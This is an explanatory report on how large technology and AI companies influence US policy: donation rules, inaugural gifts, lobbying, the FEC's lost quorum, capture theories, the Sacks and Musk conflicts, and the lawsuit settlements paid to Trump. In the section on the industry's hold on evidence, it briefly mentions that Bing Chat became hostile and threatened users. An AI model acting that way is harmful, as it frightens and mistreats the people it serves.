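# Political influence of large technology companies in Washington: donations, inauguration attendance and AI infrastructure deals

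## How companies may legally spend money to influence Washington

Large American technology companies have lobbied the federal government for decades, but they have become much more visible in Washington since the November 2024 presidential election. They helped pay for Donald Trump's second inauguration, and several of their chief executives sat behind him as he took the oath. Some have announced giant data center projects at the White House or put money into congressional elections. Observers disagree sharply about what the companies got in return and whether they gave willingly.

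Several of these companies also build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few American companies do so, because training one takes more computing power and specialist staff than most organizations can afford. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models and rent computing power to others, and Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry relies on. Federal rules for frontier AI would therefore apply to a handful of firms, all of which try to influence federal policy.

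How much a company may give depends mostly on who receives the money. It may not give a candidate any money from its own treasury, but it may give any amount to a presidential inauguration. Most of the limits below come from *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), the official chart of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law. The per-election limits ran until November 3, 2026, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025).

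| Recipient | An executive, personally | An established company PAC | The company itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | $3,500 per election | $5,000 per election | Not allowed |
| National party, main account | $44,300 per year | $15,000 per year | Not allowed |
| National party, each special account (conventions, legal disputes, headquarters) | $132,900 per year | $45,000 per year | Not allowed |
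| State and local party, federal elections | $10,000 per year | $5,000 per year | Not allowed |
| Super PAC | No limit | No limit | No limit, but federal contractors may not give |
| Inaugural committee | No limit | No limit | No limit |

### Inaugural committees

A president-elect appoints an inaugural committee to raise and spend private money on the celebrations. Congress can pay for the swearing-in, while the committee pays for the parades, galas and balls, as the FEC explained in a 2004 rulemaking document. According to the FEC's guidance *Inaugural committee reports*, the committee must register within 15 days of its appointment. Corporations and labor unions may donate any amount, but foreign nationals may not donate.

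Within 90 days of the ceremony, the inaugural committee must name every donor whose gifts total $200 or more, with the amount and date of each gift. For the inauguration of January 20, 2025, the deadline fell in April. The committee does not have to publish how it spent the money. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits, any surplus is equally hard to trace because the committee gives the tax authorities only very general information when it disbands.

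Before the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, inaugural committees did not have to name their donors and could accept foreign money. Congress changed that by making disclosure a condition of official status. Under *36 USC 510*, a committee counts as the Inaugural Committee, and gets the special privileges in the District of Columbia that come with the title, only if it agrees to disclose its donors and does so.

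Companies that employ registered lobbyists must also report inaugural gifts to Congress on a semiannual form called the LD-203, as the law firm Wiley advised clients in *Contributing to Inaugurals Transitions or Candidate Debt Retirement*. These reports do not always match what the inaugural committee tells the FEC. NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump's Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed* compared the two for 2025, when the committee raised nearly $250 million. Amazon, Microsoft and General Motors had all reported larger gifts than the committee had, in some cases by hundreds of thousands of dollars. Because the committee publishes no accounts, outsiders can hardly resolve such differences.

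### Company PACs and executives' own money

A company that wants to support candidates directly must do so through a political action committee (PAC), a separate fund it sets up. Under rules that the Supreme Court described in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), only the company's stockholders and employees may donate to the fund, though the company may pay its running costs. Each donor may give at most $5,000 a year. The PAC can give a candidate up to $10,000 in an election cycle, $5,000 for the primary and $5,000 for the general election. It reports its donors and contributions to the Federal Election Commission throughout the cycle.

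An executive can give one candidate up to $7,000, which the campaign must report, and can give much more through a party. Candidates form joint fundraising committees with the national party and its state parties, and a donor writes one check for the whole group. The parties' share of that check can reach $544,300, with $44,300 for the national committee and $10,000 for each of 50 state committees. Party committees may transfer money among themselves without limit. Until 2026, the law capped what a party could spend in coordination with its candidate, at amounts from $65,300 for most House races to about $32 million for a presidential race.

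On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al.* to strike down the caps on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wrote that a party could now act as "an alternative checking account for a campaign". Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied for the majority that disclosure and the earmarking rule already dealt with the danger. Under the earmarking rule, a gift to a party counts against the candidate limit if the donor directs it to that candidate. Kavanaugh accepted that a donor who merely expects the party to help a favored candidate does not break this rule.

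Lobbyists can also collect checks from other people and deliver them together. A campaign must name any lobbyist whose bundle exceeds $23,300, according to *Federal Election Cycle Contribution Limits Increased for 2025-2026*, a summary by the law firm Nossaman.

### Super PACs and nonprofits

Super PACs may raise unlimited sums, including from corporations, and spend them on elections. They may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them, and officeholders may not control them. AI companies and their investors used super PACs in the 2026 midterms. Federal contractors may not give to super PACs, but the ban does not cover inaugural gifts or personal donations by their executives.

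Super PACs must name their donors in regular reports to the FEC, but a group that forms late in a race can spend heavily before its first report is due. CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) that hundreds of millions of dollars had moved through groups that do not disclose their donors, including late-forming super PACs.

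Dark money is political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. Much of it passes through social welfare organizations and trade associations, which sections 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(6) of the tax code exempt from income tax. Companies and individuals may give these groups any amount. Politics cannot be a group's primary activity, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has never defined that limit as a percentage. The groups need not publish a list of donors, and since 2020 they have not had to give the names to the IRS either. A group that runs election ads must report the spending to the FEC and name donors who gave for that purpose, but not those who gave for general support.

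Companies can also give to a nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC or an inaugural committee. The public report names the nonprofit but usually not its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The Impact of Big Money and Secret Spending on Trump's Second Inauguration* found that millions of dollars reached the 2025 inaugural committee through nonprofits. A company missing from the list of inaugural donors may therefore still have contributed.

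### Lobbying and gifts toward government projects

Lobbying is paid contact with officials to shape policy, and the law does not limit how much a company may spend on it. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. It must then report its total spending every quarter, along with the names of its lobbyists, the issues they worked on and the chambers or agencies they contacted. It does not have to disclose which officials they met or what they asked for. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate collect the reports and refer suspected violations to the US attorney in Washington.

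A gap in the Act matters particularly for technology companies. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for an employer on lobbying is not a lobbyist under the Act, so a chief executive can phone the president about a pending order without the company having to report the call.

Companies can also donate to government building projects. An agency needs authority from Congress to accept gifts, and the National Park Service has it. There is no general limit on these gifts, and unlike for inaugural donations, no rule requires anyone to publish names and amounts by a fixed date. Agency ethics officials, inspectors general and Congress provide oversight, and the FEC has no role. Several large technology companies donated to the ballroom that President Trump began building at the White House in 2025. Donors gave through a nonprofit, the Trust for the National Mall, and the White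 House released a list of donors without amounts.

A promise to invest is neither a gift nor a political contribution. When a company announces a data center alongside the president, none of the limits or reporting requirements described so far apply to the announcement.

### Who enforces the rules

For most of the time since Trump returned to office, the FEC has been unable to enforce anything. It cannot act unless at least four of its six seats are filled. One Republican commissioner left in January 2025 to work for Vice President JD Vance, Trump removed the Democratic chairwoman weeks later, and another Republican resigned by the end of April, which left three commissioners. A third Republican left in October 2025. Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but by early October the Senate had not held a hearing on either. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028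 Race Looms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, put the stretch without a quorum at 19 months on December 2, the longest in half a century.

The staff still collect and publish disclosure reports, but without a quorum the commission cannot open investigations, fine anyone, write rules or give formal advice. CBS News found that the commission's backlog of enforcement cases had doubled in a year, from 154 to 307. Even in the 12 months before it lost its quorum, the commission closed only 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties.

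One pending complaint concerns the central condition on super PACs. In September 2026, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that President Trump illegally controls MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Republican candidates, citing his description of its funds as "my money that I control". MAGA Inc. denies any impropriety. The FEC currently cannot rule on the complaint.

The law still applies even though the FEC lacks a quorum. Garrett (2025), writing for the Congressional Research Service, points out that the commission can resume enforcement once it has a quorum and that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. Private parties can also sue in some circumstances when the FEC fails to act. But the Justice Department answers to the president, which makes it an awkward substitute when a complaint concerns the president's allies. The majority in the 2026 ruling on party spending relied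 on earmarking rules even though the FEC had no power to enforce them on the day of the decision. Kavanaugh answered that weak enforcement is a problem for the executive branch to fix and does not justify limits on speech.

### The line between corruption and access

Supreme Court rulings prevent Congress from banning most of this spending. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) allowed limits on gifts to candidates, because a large gift can buy an official act, but rejected limits on what people spend on their own political speech. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended the protection for independent spending to corporations. In that case, a conservative nonprofit wanted to offer a film attacking Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries, when federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts close to an election. The Court struck down that restriction but upheld the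 disclosure rules. According to the syllabus on Justia, the majority concluded that independent spending does not give rise to corruption, and that influence over officials or access to them does not make those officials corrupt.

*McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) concerned a cap on the total that one donor could give to all federal candidates and parties over two years. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for four justices, rejected the cap, and a fifth justice agreed with the result. Roberts described the hallmark of corruption as "dollars for political favors", a direct exchange of money for an official act. This definition excludes a donor's hope of gratitude or a chance to be heard. A majority of the Supreme Court adopted the same position in 2026.

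Justice John Paul Stevens argued in a 2010 dissent that this was too narrow, since a company could get its way just by threatening a politician with an advertising campaign. Democracy 21 (2025), a group that campaigns for spending limits, goes further and accuses Roberts and Justice Anthony Kennedy of changing the Court's definition of corruption while claiming to preserve it, and so of legalizing the sale of influence. Under the Court's doctrine, a company can legally spend money expressly to gain influence, so the legality of a donation is poor evidence of what the donor wanted or got. None of these rulings concerned inaugural gifts. Congress has never capped those gifts, and it is unclear whether a cap would survive a court challenge.

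### Access, quid pro quo and capture in one case

Suppose a company gives $1 million to an inaugural committee, and its chief executive attends a dinner with the new president. Eight months later, an agency drops a rule the company disliked.

The company clearly got access, meaning a chance to make its case directly to an official, with no promise of a result. The dinner is enough to show that, even if the president ignored everything the company said.

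A quid pro quo is an exchange of a payment for an official act. The evidence in the hypothetical case does not prove one, because the order of events also fits a president who campaigned against the rule and would have dropped it anyway. Proof would require evidence like that in Kagan's account of the Nixon administration. The president had his aides tell dairy producers that he would announce higher milk subsidies only if they reaffirmed a $2 million campaign pledge, and they agreed and began paying. If a similar message were found in the hypothetical case, sending the money to a committee would be no defense, because the federal bribery statute also covers payments to third parties.

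Regulatory capture is a state in which rules or their enforcement serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 statement that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The usual explanation is that a few firms gain a great deal from a favorable rule, while its costs are spread across a public that has little reason to organize. Agencies may also rely on the industry for expertise. Capture therefore requires no bribe and perhaps no donation. It can even occur through new regulation, if only large firms can afford to comply. One dropped rule is not enough to establish capture, and an observer would also want to know whether the rule had been protecting the public and whether the agency's other decisions favored the industry.

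The invented case also leaves out who approached whom, and what would have happened to the company if it had declined to give. People who look at the real record since 2024 disagree about both. Some think the companies are using donations and deals to buy rules they would not otherwise get. Others think they are paying under pressure, because a president who can withhold contracts, block exports or open investigations has made it dangerous not to. Defenders of the companies say this is ordinary advocacy, and that firms are supporting an administration that already shares their aim of building AI infrastructure quickly. Skeptics of political money think it buys much less than donors hope or critics fear, since officials mostly act on their own convictions and on what voters want.

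## The view that companies are buying policy

In his farewell address on January 15, 2025, President Joe Biden warned that an oligarchy was taking shape in America. Dwight Eisenhower had used his own farewell to warn of a military-industrial complex, and Biden said he was "equally concerned about the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex" (AP, 2025). In the Washington Post, Olorunnipa and Wootson (2025) connected the speech with technology executives who were dining with Trump at Mar-a-Lago that winter and giving millions to his inaugural committee.

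Campaign groups argue that the companies are buying policy cheaply. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, said that for the industry "a relative pittance in political spending has generated gigantic returns", in a statement quoted in Truthout's *Trump Has Shielded 165 Companies From Federal Enforcement Actions Since January*. Issue One, in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories*, accuses technology companies of "pay-to-play politics at a scale rarely seen". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, joined a coalition that issued a rival to the White House's 2025 plan for AI. The coalition said that "Big Tech interests" had written the official plan, in a statement reproduced in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026).

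The groups emphasize different things, but their case rests on four premises:

1. Technology companies spend on a scale that their opponents cannot match.
2. Spending wins access to officials.
3. Access changes what officials decide.
4. The resulting decisions depart from what the public wants.

### Spending and access

Public Citizen counted $1.2 billion in spending by technology companies that faced federal enforcement and by their executives and investors. Political spending made up $863 million of this, most of it gifts to super PACs. Another $222 million went to Trump's businesses, $76 million to lobbying and $25 million to the inauguration. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a Public Citizen study, found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, lobbied the federal government on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles in 2025, up from 1,332 people in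 2022. Corporations and their trade groups did 82 percent of the hiring.

However, other industries spend as much. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* reports that technology companies spent $314 million on lobbying in the first three quarters of 2025, less than the pharmaceutical industry's $341 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* also notes that technology companies are not the biggest spenders, and puts OpenAI's lobbying spending for all of 2025 at nearly $3 million.

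The count of AI lobbyists also overstates the AI industry's lobbying effort. Tanglis and O'Grady included anyone who mentioned AI in even one filing, and software and services firms accounted for less than a third of the corporate total. The rest worked for hospitals, retailers, banks, weapons makers and others. A hospital that buys AI tools may want strict duties on the companies that sell them. The $1.2 billion is also hard to interpret because it probably includes a great deal of Elon Musk's personal election spending.

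Critics can reply that drug companies are the wrong comparison, since they do not lobby for rules on AI models. Unions, universities and advocacy groups do, and they are far behind. All 30 of the clients that hired the most AI lobbyists in 2025 were corporations or corporate trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce alone hired 91 and Microsoft 63. Visible spending may also understate the total, because the Campaign Legal Center found that millions reached the inaugural committee through nonprofits. The premise therefore holds well for contests between the industry and advocacy groups, but it is little help in understanding contests between large companies that want different things.

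Michael Beckel of Issue One told Raw Story that industry leaders who contribute and lobby "have a prime seat at the table right now". *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a September 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump, and that Greg Brockman, another top OpenAI executive, and his wife Anna had given $25 million. It also reported that executives who disliked a proposal sometimes took their objections straight to the president.

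The heads of such important companies might get meetings without giving anything. White House staff held regular calls with executives at Anthropic, for example, although the president's best-known AI adviser had spent months attacking the company in public. Officials wanted to know what the newest models could do, and they had to ask the people who built them. But those were calls with staff about security risks, whereas fundraisers offer donors an evening with the president. Donations are clearly not the only way to get access. They probably buy more time with Trump himself, though nobody has measured how much.

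### Decisions and the public interest

The failure of a plan in August 2026 is some of the best evidence that access changes decisions. Demis Hassabis of Google had proposed an industry-funded standards body modeled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk each called Trump to object, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the calls stalled the plan.

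The executives who called to ask for light regulation may only have confirmed what Trump already thought, since his own aides had little success in persuading him that AI has serious downsides. Donors were also on both sides of the dispute. Google had helped pay for the inauguration, and Hassabis still lost. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had stopped a proposal with a single call in May. This episode is decent evidence that a few executives can do the same, but much weaker evidence that their money made the difference.

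The claims about Congress have a similar gap. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but they show only that lobbying grew while Congress passed no major law. Congress often fails to pass laws on contested subjects, with or without a lobbying campaign.

Critics rely mostly on polls to show that decisions depart from what the public wants. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72 percent of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. The Journal reports that most Americans oppose data centers in their own communities, yet Trump defends the building boom.

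Lawmakers cannot infer which rules to pass from a general wish for regulation, and specialists disagree about that as well. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) collected 14 different goals for AI regulation from 17 interviews with experts. Trump had also promised before the 2024 election to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so voters had some notice of his approach. Critics can fairly answer that people choose a president on many issues and that few of them voted on AI, but this leaves critics without a clear measure of what the public would have chosen.

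Showing that companies bought a policy requires evidence that their influence produced it, even when the policy plainly suits them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats this caution.

### Why frontier AI may be unusually open to capture

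Even without donations, some features of frontier AI could make regulatory capture easier than in other industries. Dickinson points to fast technical change, the gap between what companies and regulators know, and the small number of leading companies. A handful of companies can agree on a common position more easily than thousands can. They also know things that officials cannot easily find out, such as what went into a model's training and how it behaved in tests before release. Many of the outside experts whom officials might ask for independent advice have worked for the same companies or depend on them for computing power.

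*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the danger of capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. It argues that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies could also capture such a regulator, since AI threatens their livelihoods. Dickinson likewise concludes that legislatures should write fewer special rules for new technologies and leave more to general law on fraud, contracts and injury.

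Opponents of regulation use the same theory as Public Citizen but reach the opposite conclusion. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to win rules that would burden smaller rivals. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, Sacks later called the proposed standards body "a DMV for AI", where new models would have to wait for approval. Vice President JD Vance told reporters that companies begging for regulation looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

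One fear is that rules will be too weak to protect the public, and another is that they will be so strict that only the largest firms can comply. Wei and colleagues count either outcome as regulatory capture if industry influence produced it. They also warn that companies sometimes accuse each other of capture for selfish reasons.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

The interviews took place in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think tank staff and grantmakers, mostly in the United States. Each saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy, could add others, and said which mattered most for AI.

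| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Hold private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund university research and supply computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about models and publicize favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | Use the technical and social prestige of executives | 7 |
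| Media capture | Pay for sponsored content and co-host media events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to politicians or offer benefits such as speaking slots | 4 |

Agenda-setting often meant telling officials that regulation would let China win the AI race. It could also mean steering a discussion into engineering details, which company staff know better than anyone else in the room. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. One interviewee gave an example of information management: OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4, its leading model at the time, than about earlier models.

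Donations came near the bottom among the channels of influence, which counts against the view that influence over AI policy is mainly a matter of money. This may be partly because the interviews took place before the 2024 election and the second Trump inauguration, and before AI companies and their investors put large sums into super PACs. One expert did not yet consider donations a dominant channel but expected them to become important.

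Most interviewees who discussed the content of policy feared weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. An economist said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars. The former staffer was less sure, and suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that rivals would have to pay for them too. The interviews support Public Citizen's fear more than Sacks's.

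The interviews cannot show that either has come true. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random, and they approached nobody who was then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which interviewees treated each channel as important, not how much each channel changed policy. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence.

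Two years later, Birhane and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion, that policymakers and the public should treat capture as an emergency. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, looked for them in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. But their method measures what journalists reported, and they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The study is a useful catalog of tactics, but it does not establish that they worked.

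### The industry's hold on the evidence

Companies may not need to influence officials directly if they already control much of what officials can learn. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this argument against people who want proof of harm before governments regulate. They argue that such proof will be slow to appear if the companies that hold the relevant information have reasons to withhold it.

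Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a search assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Some users found that it became hostile and even threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from the failure. Companies also do much of the published research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

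People who hold this view compare technology companies' influence to the campaigns of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which funded doubtful science and then called for more research before anyone acted. They also criticize a 2024 article by 17 researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which asked for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of the 17, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. The article later included a note that some authors had other affiliations, but did not name them.

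The missing disclosures are a fault, since readers might have judged the article differently had they been included. They do not show that its argument is wrong, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many different people have called for evidence-based policy. The Bing Chat case also does not fully support the tobacco comparison, because users had already made the behavior public, although Microsoft kept the explanation to itself.

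Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers work and often require them to document it, much as food makers must print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues argue that uncertainty can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the missing evidence. They suggest 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

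Companies might object that the paperwork is a burden, or that it would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding items voluntarily, and that if lawmakers later go further because of the documents, that is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This seems right about reporting duties but less convincing for outside assessments, which can be expensive and require qualified assessors.

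Tran and colleagues tested the related idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and law. Public comments alone therefore look like a poor way for companies to capture regulators. The finding does not contradict Casper and colleagues, whose concern is who produces the research and what stays unpublished. Public comments also cannot show what executives tell officials in private.

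### Musk and Sacks in government

Some critics think the clearest evidence that companies are buying policy is that industry figures took government posts. Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and founded xAI, gave about $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues. Trump then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, a team that cut federal staff and contracts. Musk kept his companies. Before he started, NYU Stern's *Trump's Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) had pointed out that they had billions of dollars in government contracts.

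The White House said that Musk would step aside if he came across a conflict of interest, which left him to decide whether he had one. Musk said in his defense that his team worked in full public view. He left at the end of May 2025 and within days was publicly fighting with Trump over a tax and spending bill. The bill became law even though Musk had been the biggest donor of the 2024 election. By August 2026, though, Trump was again listening to his objections on AI. Musk's case is better evidence that money buys access than that it buys policy.

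Sacks is a venture capitalist who hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in June 2024. That December, Trump chose him as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He served as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work for the government up to 130 days a year while keeping an outside job. Sacks kept his job at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded.

Federal law generally makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the ban. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reported that Sacks received two waivers. The first, dated March 5, 2025, let him work on general policy for digital assets, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. The second covered AI. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but public documents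 showed that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. When one of those firms, Vultron, announced $22 million in funding, it advertised that a White House adviser had co-founded its investor.

In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks of steering policy to benefit the industry. According to the Journal, administration officials privately researched whether he could profit from blocking regulation.

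Sacks answered that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. Trump had fired the head of that office a month before the first waiver, which weakens this assurance. One senator complained in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website that outsiders could not check the claims in the crypto waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public.

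Sacks's motives are not clear from his advice. He told CBS News in September 2026 that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that the companies themselves must make their products safe, but someone with the same convictions and no investments could have said the same. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, said Sacks's judgment bothered him more than his conflicts of interest. Because Sacks's beliefs and financial interests favored the same policies, critics wanted him to sell all his investments or stay out of the decisions.

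In September 2025, Democrats in Congress began an inquiry into whether Sacks had exceeded his 130 days (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation*, 2025). An administration official later told The Daily Signal that his time had run out, and the outlet noted that he had not served the days consecutively. Reuters reported that he announced his departure on March 26, 2026. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Zuckerberg, Huang and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Two months after leaving the White House job, Sacks made the call that led Trump to scrap a planned order on AI.

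## The view that companies are paying under pressure from the president

In *Save America*, a book he published two months before the 2024 election, Donald Trump accused Mark Zuckerberg of plotting against him in 2020. Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would "spend the rest of his life in prison" if he did anything illegal again. In January 2025, nine days after the inauguration, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought against it. People who think companies are buying policy would call that payment an investment. Others think Meta was paying to protect itself, because a president can hurt any large company and Trump had already threatened Zuckerberg.

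When reporters asked Trump about the technology executives at his inauguration, he said they had all been with Biden and "Now they're all with me", according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump*. He added that they would get nothing from him. In *I Thought I Knew Silicon Valley. I Was Wrong*, the venture capitalist Michael Moritz attributed the change to fear and said executives were trying to avoid being "held up in a protection racket". Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented many of Silicon Valley's largest companies, spoke of "very Trump-like shakedowns" in The Mercury News' *‘Capitulation wrought by fear,’ top Silicon Valley executives mum to Trump’s extortion* (2025). Both men have ties to the industry, and a company accused of buying favors has an obvious reason to prefer to be seen as the victim, but the argument does not depend on the two men's word.

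### The theory of rent extraction

Fred McChesney, a law professor, worked out the economics of political shakedowns in the 1990s. Economists use the term "rent" for income that a company gets through politics, and they usually assume that the company asks for it and pays a politician to provide it. In *High Plains Drifters* (1998), McChesney argued that politicians can also threaten to take money that a company has earned in the market, then accept payment for leaving it alone, which he called rent extraction. A company should be as willing to pay to avoid a $1 million tax as to get a $1 million favor, and perhaps more willing, since each dollar matters more to someone who has fewer of them.

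McChesney (2002), in *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, used the example of a proposed $1 tax on a six-pack of beer. The tax would raise the price, cut sales and reduce the brewers' return on their existing breweries, so they would pay up to the amount of that loss to stop the bill. Their payments would go to politicians' campaigns, while the tax revenue would go to the Treasury, so a legislator may gain more from proposing the tax than from passing it. State politicians have slang for such proposals, including "milker bills" in California and "fetcher bills" in Illinois.

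The threat has to be believable. McChesney quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who compared politicians to the Mafia because both must occasionally punish someone who does not pay. Politicians should also take only part of what the victim could afford, since a ruined company cannot pay again. Money is easier to collect when the victims are few or well organized. Collecting 25 cents from every American to stop a $1 tax on each of them would cost more than it raised. The National Rifle Association, by contrast, has already collected money from gun owners and can hand it over.

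A president is better placed to do this than the legislators McChesney had in mind, because a president can often raise tariffs, refuse export licenses, cancel contracts or start investigations without a vote, while a member of Congress cannot pass a tax alone. emptywheel's *The Terrifying Complexity of Tech Oligarchs’ Obeisance to Trump* lists several threats that technology companies faced, including tariffs on Apple's iPhones and the loss of the legal protection that platforms have for what their users post. The targets are also few and rich, and a president can easily reach them by phone.

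Political scientists Stephen Hanson and Jeffrey Kopstein have made a related argument that Trump's government is a form of patrimonialism, or rule by a leader who treats the state as the property of his own household. They revived the term from the sociologist Max Weber, and The Atlantic's *One word describes Trump* (2025) popularized it. In Gultasli's interview *Prof. Kopstein*, Kopstein said that Americans expect wealth to produce power, but that in many countries power produces wealth. He said that staying neutral is risky for a business under such a ruler, and that a few visible punishments are enough to make everyone else careful. His examples included Elon Musk, who in his judgment lost badly when he quarreled with Trump.

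The purchase view and the pressure view predict different things:

| | If companies are buying policy | If companies are paying under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | A company asks for a favor | The president makes a threat or a demand |
| Who gives most | Companies with the most to gain | Companies with the most to lose |
| What happens to a company that refuses | It goes without the favor | It loses something it already had |
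| Where a company that pays ends up | Better off than before | No better off than before the threat |

The prediction about who gives most is less useful than the others because it is hard to test. The companies that would gain most from friendly decisions on chips, contracts and AI rules would also lose most from hostile ones. McChesney warned that nobody can tell the two kinds of payment apart just from the fact that a company paid.

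Some stories suggest that Trump moves first. Hightower (2024), in *Trump Is Not Only a Grifter, But He's Running a Protection Racket*, reposted a news story about the inaugural fund. Trump had asked about a large corporation, learned that it had not donated, and replied that "they better do it soon then". The story is second-hand and does not name the company, so it deserves little weight. In May 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, declined to join Trump's trip to the Middle East. Trump complained about Cook during the trip and threatened a 25 percent tariff on iPhones about a week later. But his complaint was about Apple's plan to make phones in India, and he had wanted manufacturers to move to the United States for years.

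### What Meta, X and YouTube paid

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. That July he sued all three, claiming they had violated his right to free speech. The claim was weak, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and in 2022 a federal judge dismissed the case against Twitter. Trump appealed. All three companies settled after he returned to office, by which time Musk owned Twitter and had renamed it X.

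| Company | Settled | Sum | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | January 2025 | $25 million | $22 million to a fund for Trump's presidential library, the rest to legal fees and other plaintiffs |
| X | February 2025 | About $10 million, according to press reports | X announced no terms |
| YouTube | September 2025 | $24.5 million | $22 million to the Trust for the National Mall, for the White House ballroom, and $2.5 million to other plaintiffs |

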